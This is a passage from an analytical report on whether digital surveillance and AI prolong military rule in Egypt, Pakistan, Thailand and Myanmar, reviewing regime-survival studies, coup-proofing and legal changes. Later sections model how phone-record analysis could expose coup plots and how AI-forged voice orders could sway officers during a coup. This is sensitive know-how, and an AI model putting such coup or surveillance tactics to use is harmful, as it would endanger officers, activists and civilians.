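Another objection is that broad controls would affect harmless customers. Internet providers need traffic-management equipment to run their networks, and Sandvine said it was ending its service gradually to avoid cutting off millions of people. This is a good reason to target particular users, and particular functions such as blocking and redirection, instead of whole categories of equipment.

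Governments also apply the controls unevenly. The United States punished Sandvine for its work in Egypt but did not punish the American company Honeywell for its camera contract in Egypt's new capital. Cameras have more innocent uses than a censorship system, which may justify some difference in treatment. They are also much easier to get from another supplier, so Huawei would probably have won the contract if the United States had banned Honeywell from taking it.

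Controls seem most useful against products that few companies can make and that need frequent repair, such as spyware that breaks into new phones. They are least useful against ordinary cameras and AI models that anyone can download. For firewalls, whether controls work depends largely on China, whose foreign ministry and internet regulator did not respond to The Globe and Mail's questions about Geedge.

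## Does digital surveillance make military rule last longer?

Digital surveillance probably helps rulers prevent some protests, but the evidence that it keeps armies in power longer is weak. Dictatorships that rely more on digital repression, which includes online censorship as well as surveillance, have fallen slightly less often than others. That difference almost vanishes when researchers follow the same regimes over time. Little of the evidence concerns AI, and the best study of AI covers the Chinese police, who answer to a ruling party.

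### Why officers give up power

Armies that govern tend to lose power sooner than parties or personal dictators do. Among regimes that had ended by 1998, those run by a group of officers had lasted about nine years on average, compared with 15 for personal dictatorships and almost 23 for single-party regimes.

Geddes (2004), in *Authoritarian Breakdown*, attributes the weakness of military rule to what officers want. Most of them care more about the army's survival and unity than about holding office, and they most fear a war between parts of the army. If governing splits the officers into hostile camps, most would rather join in handing power to civilians than fight each other for it. They can also return to soldiering, whereas a party official who loses office may have no other career.

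Geddes acknowledges that officers in some armies mainly want to get rich, and gives Thailand in some periods as an example. Egypt's officers, with their factories and building projects, may also have more to lose than the typical officer she describes.

*Military Rule* (Geddes, Frantz and Wright, 2014) uses "strongman" for a general whose fellow officers can no longer control him, and "military regime" for rule by officers who can restrain their leader. About 43 percent of the military regimes that ended between 1946 and 2010 fell to insurgency, popular uprising or invasion, compared with more than 90 percent of personal dictatorships, a category that includes strongman rule. Strongmen are more likely to face prison, exile or death after losing power, so they have more reason to hold on to it.

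Surveillance of the public should therefore be more useful to a strongman than to a junta that could negotiate its exit from power. Such surveillance does little about quarrels among generals, and Yoo and Moon (2025) note in *Digital Repression Beyond the Masses* that regime insiders oust most authoritarian leaders.

Protests have become a greater danger to dictatorships. *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) counts 198 dictatorships that fell between 1946 and 2000. Coups removed about a third of them and protests 16 percent. Between 2001 and 2017, coups removed about 9 percent of those that fell and protests 23 percent. These figures cover all kinds of dictatorship and stop before the run of coups in Africa that began in 2020.

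### Fewer protests, more torture

Frantz and colleagues combined six ratings by country specialists into an index. The ratings measured how far each government censored, monitored and shut down social media, filtered and shut down the internet, and created social networks under its own control. The researchers compared each dictatorship's score with what happened there the following year, from 2001 to 2017. One unit on the index is slightly more than a standard deviation, a common measure of how much regimes differ.

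In an average year, a dictatorship had a 58 percent chance of at least one anti-government protest. When a regime's index rose by one unit, that chance fell by 4 to 6 percentage points. In a separate test, a measure based on the number of protests in a year fell by 6 to 10 percent. Both tests controlled for population, the leader's time in office and the government's technical capacity.

This is the paper's most useful result for judging surveillance because it comes from comparing each regime with itself over time. But even with this decline, most dictatorships would have protests in a typical year. The number of protests is also a poor guide to whether any of them could bring down a government.

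Frantz and colleagues found that torture and political killings tended to increase in years when digital repression increased, although rulers might be expected to use less violence once they can prevent protests by digital means. They argue that the authorities can use digital tools to identify whom to arrest, which makes violence more precise and less likely to provoke a backlash.

Other research fits this explanation. In *Repression in the Digital Age*, Anita Gohdes argues that governments that keep the internet open and monitor it can choose their victims more precisely, while shutdowns coincide with larger and more indiscriminate violence. According to *How Authoritarianism Transforms*, Xu Xu likewise found that digital surveillance led to more targeted repression and made it cheaper for a dictator to buy support, presumably because he no longer had to placate people he could single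 out for punishment.

Frantz and colleagues' Egyptian example is much weaker than their statistics. They write that the authorities arrested at least 33 opposition figures because of the phone attacks exposed in 2019. But 33 was the number of people targeted, and The New York Times named only three of them as detained.

### How much longer would a regime last?

Dictatorships in the study had an average 3.7 percent risk of collapse in any year. Comparing different regimes, Frantz and colleagues estimated that the risk was about 1.3 percentage points lower for each extra unit of digital repression. Because the risk recurs every year, this difference adds up. A regime with a yearly risk of 3.7 percent has about a 69 percent chance of lasting a decade (0.963 to the tenth power), compared with about 78 percent at a yearly risk of 2.4 percent.

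| Yearly risk of collapse | Chance of lasting ten years |
|---|---|
| 3.7% (the average) | 69% |
| 2.7% (one point lower) | 76% |
| 2.4% (1.3 points lower) | 78% |
| 1.7% (two points lower) | 84% |

So about nine more out of 100 average dictatorships would survive the decade. The rows for one and two points cover the range of the estimate, which was about one point early in the period and about two near its end.

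The benefit for a military regime could be quite different. Frantz and colleagues controlled for whether a senior officer led each regime, but they did not estimate a separate effect for officer-led regimes. A regime that lasts nine years on average has a yearly risk of falling of roughly 11 percent and only about a 31 percent chance of lasting ten years. If digital repression lowered its yearly risk by the same 1.3 percentage points, that chance would rise to about 36 percent, so the regime would still probably fall within the decade.

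### Why the estimate may not show cause and effect

Regimes with a lot of digital repression differ from others in many ways. A government with loyal officials and plenty of money can buy better equipment, but it would probably last longer even without it. Frantz and colleagues adjusted for income per person and several other differences, but they could not measure some, such as the army's loyalty.

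One way around this problem is to compare each regime with itself over time. If digital repression prolongs a regime's life, the regime's risk of losing power should fall in the years after repression increases. Frantz and colleagues ran this test and found an effect close to zero. Even the comparison between regimes was not statistically significant when they used two other standard methods.

Digital repression may still be useful to rulers despite the near-zero result. Only 41 regimes collapsed during the period, so there are few cases from which to detect a modest effect. Some governments may also have increased repression because they were already in trouble, which could hide a real benefit. The study gives fairly good evidence that digital repression reduces protest, but weak evidence that it extends a regime's life.

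The results are also hard to apply to the four armies in this report. The sample includes Egypt before 2011 and after 2013, Thailand after the 2014 coup, Myanmar, and Pakistan until 2008. Pakistan's army has kept its veto under elected governments since then, so the study does not cover its current power. The dataset also leaves out countries where the state has lost control of most of its territory in a civil war, which might now exclude Myanmar.

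### An index without AI

None of the six ratings measures whether a government uses facial recognition or any other AI. A regime can score highly by switching off the internet, which doesn't require AI. Myanmar comes sixth in Frantz and colleagues' ranking of average scores since 2000, ahead of China, although for much of that time few people in Myanmar had internet access and its government had no surveillance industry comparable to China's. The index evidently measures how harshly a government treats the internet more than how advanced its tools are.

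A high score does not guarantee survival either. Tunisia's regime ranked third, and protesters overthrew it in 2011. President Mubarak's government in Egypt, which fell the same year, scored higher than Sisi's has.

The data could also understate what AI can do now. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) argues that AI sharply reduces the money and labour needed to monitor a whole population. Frantz and colleagues cite an estimate that East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had one spy for every 66 citizens. At that rate, Egypt would need about 1.6 million spies. A government that could get similar information from software might gain far more than the regimes of 2001 to 2017 did.

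Newer research does not necessarily fill this gap. In *Digital Authoritarianism*, Lucaccini (2025) uses the same family of ratings to compare the tools that different governments choose. She finds that closed regimes rely mainly on surveillance, manipulation and shutdowns, while democracies have more capacity but generally hold back. She does not test whether digital repression keeps governments in power.

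### A model of prevention

*Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights* (Dragu and Lupu, 2020) uses game theory to predict what happens when the same technology helps both rulers and their opponents. Phones, for example, make it easier both to organise a march and to find its organisers.

Their model has two players, who choose at the same time. The government decides how much effort, r, to put into preventive repression, such as monitoring activists before they can organise. S(r) is the probability that this stops the opposition at an early stage. The opposition decides how much effort, p, to put into organising, and G(p) is the probability that it brings down the government if nobody has stopped it. The total risk to the government is therefore:

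**Chance of downfall = [1 − S(r)] × G(p)**

Effort is costly to both sides, and better technology lowers the cost for each.

In the model, better technology always leads to more preventive repression, because it makes monitoring easier and because the government expects its opponents to organise more. The opposition may make more effort or less, because organising becomes easier but also more likely to fail.

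The government's overall risk can therefore go either way. Suppose it stops half of all opposition movements early, and those that remain have a 10 percent chance of success. The chance of downfall is 5 percent. New technology then lets the government stop 60 percent of them. If the rest still have a 10 percent chance, the risk falls to 4 percent. But if the same technology raises their chance to 15 percent, the risk rises to 6 percent. (These numbers are invented.)

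The result is clearer for a tool that helps only the government. Preventive repression then increases, the opposition makes less effort, and the government is less likely to fall. Dragu and Lupu give the example of automated facial recognition, which they say has little use for opposition groups. If they are right, facial recognition should help rulers more reliably than phones and social media do.

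The model also implies that people usually judge surveillance in a biased way. A study of only large protest movements includes the cases where prevention failed and omits the movements that never formed, so surveillance could look useless even if it had stopped most opponents early.

But this model treats the government as a single player, so it leaves out generals who refuse orders and regiments that change sides. Geddes's research suggests that military regimes often end through such divisions. The model is therefore more informative about the threat from popular protest than about the total risk to an army in power.

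In *Are Digital Technologies Helping Autocrats Stay in Power?*, a 2022 article for general readers, Dragu and Lupu suggest that Sisi learned from Mubarak's failure to use digital surveillance effectively. They write that Egypt had seen no protest movement like the Arab Spring in ten years, and that preventive repression may be part of the reason. The mass protests before the 2013 coup fall within those ten years, but their description is broadly right for the period since Sisi took power.

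### What happened when Chinese police bought AI

The strongest evidence that AI itself can reduce unrest comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) matched police contracts with facial recognition firms to 9,267 protests, public demands and threats reported in the news between 2014 and 2020. Police bought more of the technology in the three months after local unrest. Purchases rose only slightly beforehand, so the police seem to have been responding to the unrest.

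It is hard to measure whether facial recognition works because places with more unrest buy more of it, so a simple comparison could make it appear to cause protests. Beraja and colleagues got around this by using the weather, which the police cannot control. Rain, thunder and poor visibility affect whether people gather, especially when there is unrest elsewhere in the country. They could then test whether weather that usually brings people out had less effect where the police already owned more facial recognition.

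The weather's effect on unrest was about a quarter smaller where the police's total AI purchases were one standard deviation larger, and about half as large where the police had also bought more high-resolution cameras. Cameras alone made no clear difference, and neither did AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools. The latter result makes it less likely that well-run cities simply had both more technology and less unrest.

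When a government announces how many cameras it has installed, only a few of them may be able to recognise faces, as in Karachi.

Police forces also hired fewer people after buying the technology, and a larger share of their recruits worked at desks. This supports the idea that AI can replace some of the labour of repression.

Still, these results do not establish that surveillance makes a regime last longer. The police did not buy the technology at random, so other differences between cities could explain part of the effect. Most of the unrest was local and did not threaten the Communist Party. Beraja and colleagues caution that China's stability does not come mainly from AI. China also has well-funded police and a disciplined party nationwide, while Myanmar's army cannot enter many of the country's districts.

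### Do people get used to being watched?

Surveillance may lose some of its effect once it is no longer new. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, studied two pilot surveillance projects in China that happened to overlap with national surveys. People complied more with the authorities soon after the systems arrived, partly because they monitored their own behavior and one another's. The effect faded as they got used to the systems and reassessed the risk of breaking the rules. Obeying everyday rules is different from staying out of a revolt, but a ruler who relied on fear of new cameras might need to keep making arrests to sustain that fear.

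A government that frightens people into silence may also learn less about their grievances, although it can still read their messages. *Surveillance Silences the Informed*, a survey experiment in Kazakhstan, found that reminding people of surveillance raised the share who declined to answer politically sensitive questions by 3.3 percentage points. The reminder had no effect on a question about working hours, and telling people that their answers were encrypted did not make them more open.

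Exposing digital control can reduce public support for it. In *Knowing Is Disturbing*, researchers gave Chinese citizens information about digital control that the authorities usually conceal. Their support for it dropped significantly, especially when the information was about surveillance. Leaks like those about Pakistan's firewall and Thailand's Cyber Team could have a similar effect, though public opinion is likely to matter more in countries with competitive elections.

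### The test in the four countries

Myanmar is the hardest case to reconcile with the claim that surveillance prolongs military rule. The authorities digitized the identity records of nearly the whole population in 2022, but over the next two years the army suffered its worst defeats in decades and lost much of the country. An identity database could do little to help soldiers defend a hilltop base against an opposing army.

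Digital surveillance may have helped the army more in the cities, which it kept. But soldiers had crushed the mass protests there with gunfire in the spring of 2021, a year before the digitization began. PSMS checks could have made it harder for the movement to recover, and the arrests at checkpoints and hotels are evidence that the checks did it some damage. Nobody can say how many urban fighters or strike organisers would otherwise have remained active. The army's recovery since 2024 is due more to conscripts, aircraft and Chinese pressure on its enemies than to surveillance.

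In Pakistan, phone monitoring did not prevent the attacks on military sites in May 2023, though the authorities used phone records to find suspects afterwards. Candidates aligned with Imran Khan's party came first in the 2024 election despite the stronger firewall, Khan's imprisonment and the government's suspension of mobile phone service on election day.

Yet Pakistan's army kept power, which also counts against a simple reading of the election. Surveillance may have helped it to weaken Khan's party between elections, and the leaked recordings gave judges a reason to be afraid. But the arrests and the deal with Khan's rivals are easier to connect with the outcome, and they could have kept the party out of government even without any phone tapping.

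Thailand's voters also defied their generals in 2023, when a reformist party came first despite spyware and online campaigns against activists. The appointed senate then kept the party's leader out of office. Because the army can block a winner by legal means, its veto may depend less on surveillance than a strongman's rule does.

Egypt best fits the claim that digital surveillance prolongs military rule. Sisi has been in power for more than a decade without an uprising on the scale of 2011. But mass arrests like those of September 2019 could deter protest even without spyware, so it is unclear how much surveillance has helped keep him in power.

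### Money, allies and divided opponents

Money may explain both a regime's surveillance and its survival. After the 2013 coup, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Kuwait gave and lent Egypt billions of dollars. In 2024, during a severe currency shortage, an Emirati state fund agreed to a $35 billion deal centred on a stretch of Egypt's Mediterranean coast. Such money helps a government pay soldiers and import food, and leaves more to spend on cameras. A statistical study that compared Egypt with a poorer regime could easily attribute the effects of the money to the cameras.

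Foreign support can also change the course of a war directly. China brokered the return of Lashio to Myanmar's army, which the army could not have achieved by improving its checkpoints.

Political parties may also explain why some military regimes last longer. Geddes and colleagues report that regimes whose military rulers later created a supporting party lasted, on average, about three times as long as those without one. Myanmar's generals have such a party. A party gives civilians a stake in the regime and makes its leader less dependent on other officers. This comparison has the same weakness as the one for digital repression, since rulers who are already secure may find it easier to build a party. But the threefold difference is far larger than any that Frantz and colleagues found for digital repression.

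Divisions among the military's opponents matter in all four countries. Many secular Egyptians supported the removal of the Muslim Brotherhood's president in 2013 and later became targets themselves. Khan's rivals in Pakistan and the Pheu Thai party in Thailand took office through arrangements with the generals that shut out a more popular party. In Myanmar, some ethnic armies signed ceasefires while others kept fighting.

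Surveillance can deepen such divisions, so these explanations partly overlap. A leaked call can turn politicians against each other, and activists who suspect an informer may stop sharing their plans. But generals exploited rivalries among civilians long before they had digital tools, and Pheu Thai had obvious reasons to want office whether or not it was under surveillance.

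## Does AI protect a ruling general from other officers?

AI could make it riskier for officers to plot against a ruling general. A plot needs many people to keep a secret, and software can search their phone records for signs of it. But no public evidence shows that any of these four armies uses AI this way. Myanmar's intelligence service reportedly watches the armed forces, by unknown methods. A new law in Pakistan lets the army chief dismiss almost any officer in the three services, which may protect him better than surveillance would. The people who run the surveillance can also become a threat, and Myanmar's generals decided in 2004 that theirs had.

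### Guards who can turn on their employer

A ruler needs soldiers strong enough to defeat rebels and foreign armies, but soldiers that strong can also overthrow the ruler. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) cites an estimate that coups caused more than two-thirds of the unconstitutional changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002.

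McMahon and Slantchev argue that a dangerous enemy can make a coup less attractive, because an officer who seizes power during a war also has to win the war. They say this is overlooked by the usual conclusion that a ruler is most at risk when a serious threat forces him to build up the army.

Their model has a ruler and a general. A loyal general gets a benefit, b, from the existing regime, provided he defeats the outside threat, which can be a foreign army or a rebellion. If he stages a coup, he pays a cost, c, and has to beat the ruler's guards as well as the outside threat. Winning both fights gives him full power, which is worth 1, and losing either gives him nothing. A coup therefore pays when:

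**Chance of defeating the threat × (chance of beating the guards − b) > c**

Suppose the general has a 75 percent chance of beating the guards, b is 0.3 and c is 0.1 (all invented numbers). If he also has a 75 percent chance of defeating the outside enemy, the left side is about 0.34 and he does better by staging a coup. If a stronger enemy reduces that second chance to 20 percent, the left side falls to 0.09 and he stays loyal.

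In this model, the danger arises because the general usually knows more than the ruler about the enemy's strength. A ruler who overestimates a rebellion may give the general enough troops to make a coup worthwhile. If he underestimates it, the army will stay loyal but may lose. The dilemma weakens as the ruler's estimate gets closer to the army's. Software that searches satellite images could therefore help protect a ruler without spying on officers, by giving him independent information about the war. It would be much less useful if it relied on those officers' reports.

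McMahon and Slantchev also cite two studies that found coups less likely during wars and crises. This is consistent with recent events in Myanmar, where Min Aung Hlaing kept his command through the army's worst defeats in decades. Any officer who replaced him in early 2024 would have inherited a losing war. But his rivals may also have held back because they feared arrest or had too few allies.

### How rulers coup-proof an army

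Coup-proofing is what a ruler does to keep armed subordinates from seizing power. One common method is to build up forces outside the army's command, such as a presidential guard or militarised police, which plotters would also have to defeat. The political scientist Erica De Bruin calls this counterbalancing. Coups are less likely to succeed against rulers who use it, according to Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions about How to Prevent Coups D’état*, an article about her research. But regular officers may resent a rival force that gets the best pay and equipment, which could give them a new reason to plot.

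Rulers also promote officers who would lose out if the regime changed. Saddam Hussein recruited heavily from his own Sunni Arab minority for Iraq's security services. Others buy loyalty with money, keep the army short of resources, purge it or make it harder for units to communicate with each other.

Several of these methods make an army worse at fighting. Some scholars have suggested that dictators choose incompetent officers on purpose. McMahon and Slantchev doubt this, because a bad general needs more troops and money to win the same war. They think a ruler would do better to appoint a good general and give him fewer troops and less money.

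Sharing power is a gentler alternative. Meng and Paine argue in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability* that regimes founded by rebels tend to last because their leaders had to delegate control to commanders during the fighting. That shared history makes their later promises to each other easier to believe.

Coup-proofing can also push disloyal officers towards something other than a coup. Theodore McLauchlin, whose research Inkstick describes, argues that officers shut out of the capital and senior posts may gradually build a network, avoid surveillance and start a rebellion. Paine, in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, points out that an army can also betray a ruler by not defending him against an uprising. Egypt's army did this to President Mubarak in 2011. Commanders can decide to do this in a few days, so software that looks for months of secret contacts might find nothing.

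### What phone records could reveal about a plot

A coup usually needs help from units that answer to different commanders, so the plotters must approach officers who control troops near the capital, often without knowing whether they will join. An analyst could compare phone companies' call and location records with duty rosters and notice, for example, that a tank commander and a communications officer with no shared work had met five times in a month.

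AI could help a ruling general monitor thousands of officers at once. A program could learn each officer's usual contacts and movements, then flag sudden changes. Software could also check fuel and ammunition requests for signs that a unit was preparing to move without orders.

Even a small risk of exposure for each plotter adds up quickly. If each of 20 plotters has an independent 5 percent chance of exposure, the chance that the plot stays secret is 0.95^20, or about 36 percent. If the risk is 10 percent each, the chance falls to about 12 percent.

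| Number of plotters | Plot stays secret at 1% risk each | At 5% each | At 10% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 77% | 59% |
| 20 | 82% | 36% | 12% |
| 40 | 67% | 13% | 1% |

This could change the decision of the general in the earlier example. If exposure always stops a coup, a 36 percent chance of keeping the plot secret cuts his chance of beating the guards from 75 percent to 27 percent. His benefit from staying loyal is 0.3, so he would now gain more by staying loyal than by attempting a coup, however weak the outside enemy is.

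Plotters share meeting places, chat groups and friends, so their risks of exposure are not independent. A whole group can be exposed by one careless message or protected by one good precaution. Suppose that in half of all plots, a friend in the intelligence service hides the evidence and nobody is at risk, while in the other half each plotter has a 10 percent risk of exposure. The average risk is still 5 percent, but a plot of 20 people now has about a 56 percent chance of staying secret. The simple calculation, which assumes independent risks, can therefore exaggerate how much surveillance protects a ruler.

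False alarms are another problem, because officers have many innocent reasons to meet. If 20 of an army's 5,000 officers were plotting, software that flagged 90 percent of the plotters and 2 percent of everyone else would pick out 18 plotters and about 100 loyal officers. A ruler who arrested them all would mostly punish loyal people and anger their friends. Developers would also struggle to measure the error rates in advance, since any one army provides very few real plots.

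Surveillance could still deter plots without detecting any. An officer who believes the army monitors his phone may refuse even to listen to a plotter. He may also report the plotter in case the approach is a test of his loyalty.

### Khin Nyunt and the danger of a strong spy service

The people who watch an army learn which officers are corrupt, ambitious or unhappy. They can use this knowledge for blackmail, or hide a plot of their own. A ruler can divide the work among several agencies, but each may then see only part of a conspiracy. Selth (2026), in *Myanmar's intelligence chiefs*, finds that throughout the period since independence, Myanmar's leaders have wanted one person to direct all intelligence work but have also feared anyone who could.

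General Khin Nyunt became Myanmar's chief of intelligence in 1983, the year of a purge of the military's spy agencies. He built a huge organisation that dominated national affairs. After 1994, one of its branches, the Office of Strategic Studies, became so influential that people called it "a state within the state".

In 2004 the other generals arrested Khin Nyunt, who was by then also prime minister, and dismantled military intelligence. They imprisoned, sacked or transferred more than 3,000 officers. The police Special Branch took over most civilian intelligence, and the army's 12 regional commanders took over the intelligence needed for military operations.

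Three years later Buddhist monks led mass protests known as the Saffron Revolution. Selth writes that the unrest convinced the generals they needed a powerful, well-coordinated intelligence service, so they restored the old one with a different command structure.

The 2004 purge probably left the generals less well informed, but a stronger intelligence service might not have prevented the protests. A much larger uprising broke out in 1988, when Khin Nyunt had been intelligence chief for five years. No coup followed the purge, so the senior generals evidently managed for a time without the service that had been best placed to watch their officers.

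Min Aung Hlaing relied heavily on intelligence officers after his 2021 coup. Ye Win Oo, the intelligence chief since 2020, led the soldiers who arrested Aung San Suu Kyi and then joined the new ruling council. Two former intelligence chiefs also sat on the council, and another became acting president.

Ye Win Oo became commander-in-chief of Myanmar's military on 30 March 2026. He was the first intelligence chief to rise that high, according to Reuters' *Myanmar's former spymaster Ye Win Oo rises to become military chief* (2026). Six people, including diplomats, analysts and a defector, told Reuters that he was chosen mainly for his loyalty to Min Aung Hlaing. Ye Win Oo owed his rise largely to Min Aung Hlaing and did not attend the elite academy that trained many other senior officers. He therefore probably had fewer powerful friends of his own, which may have made him seem safer.

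An analyst in contact with military officials expected Ye Win Oo to obey the president for at least two years. After that, he could be more dangerous than Khin Nyunt was, because he spent years gathering information about other people and now also commands the fighting units, which Khin Nyunt never did. Min Aung Hlaing has limited this risk somewhat by giving the intelligence post to another officer, Kyaw Ko Htike. Selth sees no move to restore the independence that Khin Nyunt had.

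Reuters has reported that Min Aung Hlaing occasionally detains senior officers to control potential rivals. He can do this without AI, but he needs someone he trusts to tell him which officers to detain.

### Pakistan's army chief gains power over the other services

Pakistan's army chief, Field Marshal Asim Munir, has gained protection from rivals mainly through legislation. The 27th Amendment to the constitution, which took effect in November 2025, made him Chief of Defence Forces as well as army chief. It also abolished the post of chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Committee, which had coordinated the three services. A new National Strategic Command oversees the nuclear forces. Its commander must come from the army, and the prime minister appoints him on the army chief's recommendation.

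The Gazette of Pakistan's *Twenty seventh Amendment Act, 2025* (2025) gives officers of five-star rank lifelong immunity from prosecution and requires a two-thirds majority in parliament to remove them. Chatham House says the two-thirds requirement applies to the Chief of Defence Forces. The difference does not affect Munir, who is the only five-star officer, but a future Chief of Defence Forces without a fifth star would have neither protection.

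The National Assembly's *Defense Forces of Pakistan Act, 2026* gave Munir operational command of all three services in August 2026. It also lets him retire, release or discharge anyone subject to military law, refuse a resignation, or keep someone in service. The only exceptions are officers appointed under Article 243 of the constitution, which covers the heads of the services and the commander of the National Strategic Command.

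The Express Tribune's *NA passes Defence Forces Act 2026, amendments to National Command Authority Act* (2026) says the Chief of Defence Forces can reduce a person's retirement age, but the Act uses the word "relax", which more naturally means letting a favoured officer stay longer.

The Act goes further than some observers expected. They predicted in Dawn's *Military overhaul* (2025) that the navy and air force chiefs would keep control of promotions and transfers up to three-star rank. The Act's list of personnel powers does not include promotions, but Munir can now dismiss an air force officer whom the air chief wants to keep. The *Defense Forces of Pakistan Act, 2026* (The Gazette of Pakistan, 2026) overrides the separate army, navy and air force laws and applies from 13 November 2025, nine months before parliament passed it.

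This power could be more useful against a plot than better surveillance. Software may lead a ruler to suspect an officer without providing enough proof for a court martial. The Act lists no grounds that Munir must show before retiring someone, so he could remove a suspect without mentioning a plot. According to Dawn, a separate change to the Army Act allows a deputy to exercise the army chief's powers only if the chief recommends it. That makes it harder for a government to build up an alternative to him.

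Officials justify the new structure by saying that modern war requires the services to work together. Dawn accepts much of this argument, noting that the old chairman had no operational command and that the services often behaved like separate bureaucracies. A retired general told the newspaper that Pakistan's navy had learned from the radio that the 1971 war with India had begun. South Asian Voices, a website on the region's security, has also published the argument that a single command reduces duplication and the risk of accidental escalation. A single command could also make it easier to combine data from drones, radar and satellites.

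But the Act's statement of purpose weakens the case for urgent change. It calls Pakistan's response in the 2025 conflict with India "a textbook demonstration" of the services working together, which they did under the old structure. According to Dawn, the United States and India have tried to improve coordination without making the army chief the commander of the other services. Asif Yasin Malik, a retired general and former defence secretary, told Dawn that the amendment seemed designed to benefit one individual.

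Malik's criticism is persuasive because joint command could justify a single headquarters but not lifelong immunity. The government also gave parliament little time to consider either change. Andreopoulos, in *For Pakistan's army, with greater power comes greater impunity*, notes that the 2026 Act went from cabinet approval to the president's signature in one day. The Express Tribune reported that when an opposition member complained that her side had no copies of the legislation, the law minister replied that it was on members' tablets.

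The changes protect Munir from officers below him more than they protect civilians, because the generals who led Pakistan's coups in 1958, 1977 and 1999 all already commanded the army. Andreopoulos observes that Munir has instead gained power inside civilian institutions and argues that this arrangement is already proving more durable, but one year is too short to be sure.

The effect of the changes on spying is less clear. JURIST's *How Pakistan’s 27th Constitutional Amendment Shields Its Army Chief From Accountability* (2025) says that the army chief will also command the intelligence branches. The amended Article 243 does not mention these branches, but Munir can now discharge the military officers who hold the senior posts in ISI, the main spy agency. This gives him a strong hold over the people who can use LIMS, the phone-monitoring system, and makes it riskier for any of them to turn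 it against him.

### Online lies about rivals

A ruler can also use digital tools to discredit powerful rivals in public. Yoo and Moon studied 81 authoritarian countries between 2000 and 2014 and found that leaders were more likely to stay in power where their regimes used online disinformation more actively. They argue that false stories discourage rivals from organising or speaking out and help a leader justify purges.

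This is some of the most relevant statistical evidence on digital tools and insider threats, but it does not show that AI protects generals. It measures disinformation, not surveillance of officers, and the data end years before language models made false stories easy to write. Yoo and Moon's "opposition elites" can also include politicians who command no troops. The disinformation may also be partly a result of a leader's security, since a secure leader may find it easier to run a propaganda operation.

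It is also unclear whether such stories would work well inside an army. Officers who have served with the accused for twenty years may be harder to fool than the public. Even if they didn't believe the stories, they might conclude that he had lost the ruler's favour and avoid him.

### Where spying on officers is documented

The most direct published statement about current spying on soldiers comes from Selth, who writes that Myanmar's authorities have relied more on informers and technical sources since the 2021 coup to monitor the security forces as well as civilians. He does not name a system or describe a case, so it is unknown whether the technical sources involve AI or only phone taps. PSMS, the identity-checking system, can catch deserters, but it searches for people on a wanted list and would not reveal a plot among generals who are not on it.

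In Pakistan, the best-known allegation, addressed in the 1997 Supreme Court ruling, is that Benazir Bhutto's civilian government tapped the phones of senior military officers. ISI could use LIMS to tap officers' phones today without phone companies seeing it, but no public evidence shows that it has.

In Egypt, the evidence that AI protects the president from other officers is circumstantial. President Sisi has reason to watch the army, which removed his two predecessors, and he has several intelligence services that can check on one another. His new military headquarters, the Octagon, could combine their information, but official descriptions do not mention monitoring officers. Thai commanders have a similar motive, because factions inside the army have often carried out coups. However, the known victims of Pegasus spyware in Thailand were mainly activists and academics, and the leaked army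 papers concerned politicians and other critics.

This lack of evidence doesn't reliably show what happens inside these armies. Researchers found spyware on the phones of Thai activists and an Egyptian politician because the owners handed them over for testing. An officer who did that would risk his career and might seem to have something to hide.

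## Could AI make a new military takeover easier?

AI could help plotters deceive other officers in the first hours of a coup, but none of these four militaries has machines that could replace the soldiers a coup needs. The argument that AI will make takeovers much easier is mostly about systems these armies do not yet own. Myanmar's generals seized power in 2021 with rifles, wire cutters and a television announcement. Thailand's army has gained popularity and influence since its 2025 border conflict with Cambodia without staging a coup.

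### Joining the side that will win

Plotters who keep their secret still have to win over officers outside the plot, or at least persuade them to stay out of the way. Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) studies how plotters do this, using records of 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants. It treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person does best by making the same choice as everyone else. Officers join the side they expect to win, even if they dislike it, because backing the loser is dangerous.

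A simple rule, which is an illustration and not Singh's own formula, shows how sure an officer must be. Suppose he would gain G by joining a successful coup and lose L by joining a failed one, and can stay out at no cost. If p is the chance of success, his expected gain is p × G and his expected loss is (1 − p) × L. Joining pays when the gain is larger, which means:

**Chance of success > L ÷ (G + L)**

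If he would lose four times as much from failure as he would gain from success (L = 4 and G = 1), the chance of success must exceed 80 percent, and few officers could be that confident in the middle of the night.

Staying out may also be risky for the officer. If the new rulers would purge those who held back, and he counts that as a loss of 3, the chance of success he needs before joining falls to 4 ÷ (1 + 4 + 3), or 50 percent. Plotters can therefore recruit people by threatening bystanders as well as by promising rewards.

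A coup's chance of success depends on how many other units join. For example, five commanders might be willing to join only once they believed that two, two, three, four and five units, respectively, were already in revolt. If the plotters have only one unit, nobody else joins. But a false report of a second unit would bring in the first two commanders, raising the real total to three. That would be enough for the next commander, and the other two would follow in turn.

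Singh concludes that plotters should seize the main broadcasting stations and announce that they have already won, without dwelling on their grievances. He calls this "making a fact", according to Australian Outlook. Senior generals do it best because their connections let them control what other officers hear. He also finds that street protests rarely stop a coup that is otherwise succeeding.

The historian Danny Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, accepts the basic theory but thinks Singh underrates ideology and civilians. Seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana. In 1936, rebel officers with sympathisers among the generals held much of central Tokyo until the emperor ordered the army to crush the revolt. A Thai king's word could matter similarly. In Turkey in 2016, rebels seized a television station and declared victory, but President Erdogan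 reached the public through an aide's phone, and crowds surrounded the tanks.

### Forged orders and silent phones

Plotters can now use AI to imitate a commander's voice, which gives them a new way to "make a fact". Suppose an officer thinks a coup has a 50 percent chance of succeeding, then receives a faked voice message in which his corps commander says the whole corps has joined. If he believes such a message is eight times as likely in a successful coup as in a failing one, his estimate rises to 89 percent, above the 80 percent he needs to join.

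But if he knows that anyone can fake the commander's voice, he may think the message only one and a half times as likely in a successful coup. His estimate rises to just 60 percent, and he stays in barracks. (These ratios are invented.) Forgery would therefore work best against an army that did not expect it. Once officers expected it, they would also doubt genuine messages, including those from real coup leaders.

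The officer could call his commander back, so plotters would want to jam the network as well. But jamming would hamper them too, because they need to hear from their own units and spread the news that they are winning. A sudden silence could also warn loyal troops that something is wrong.

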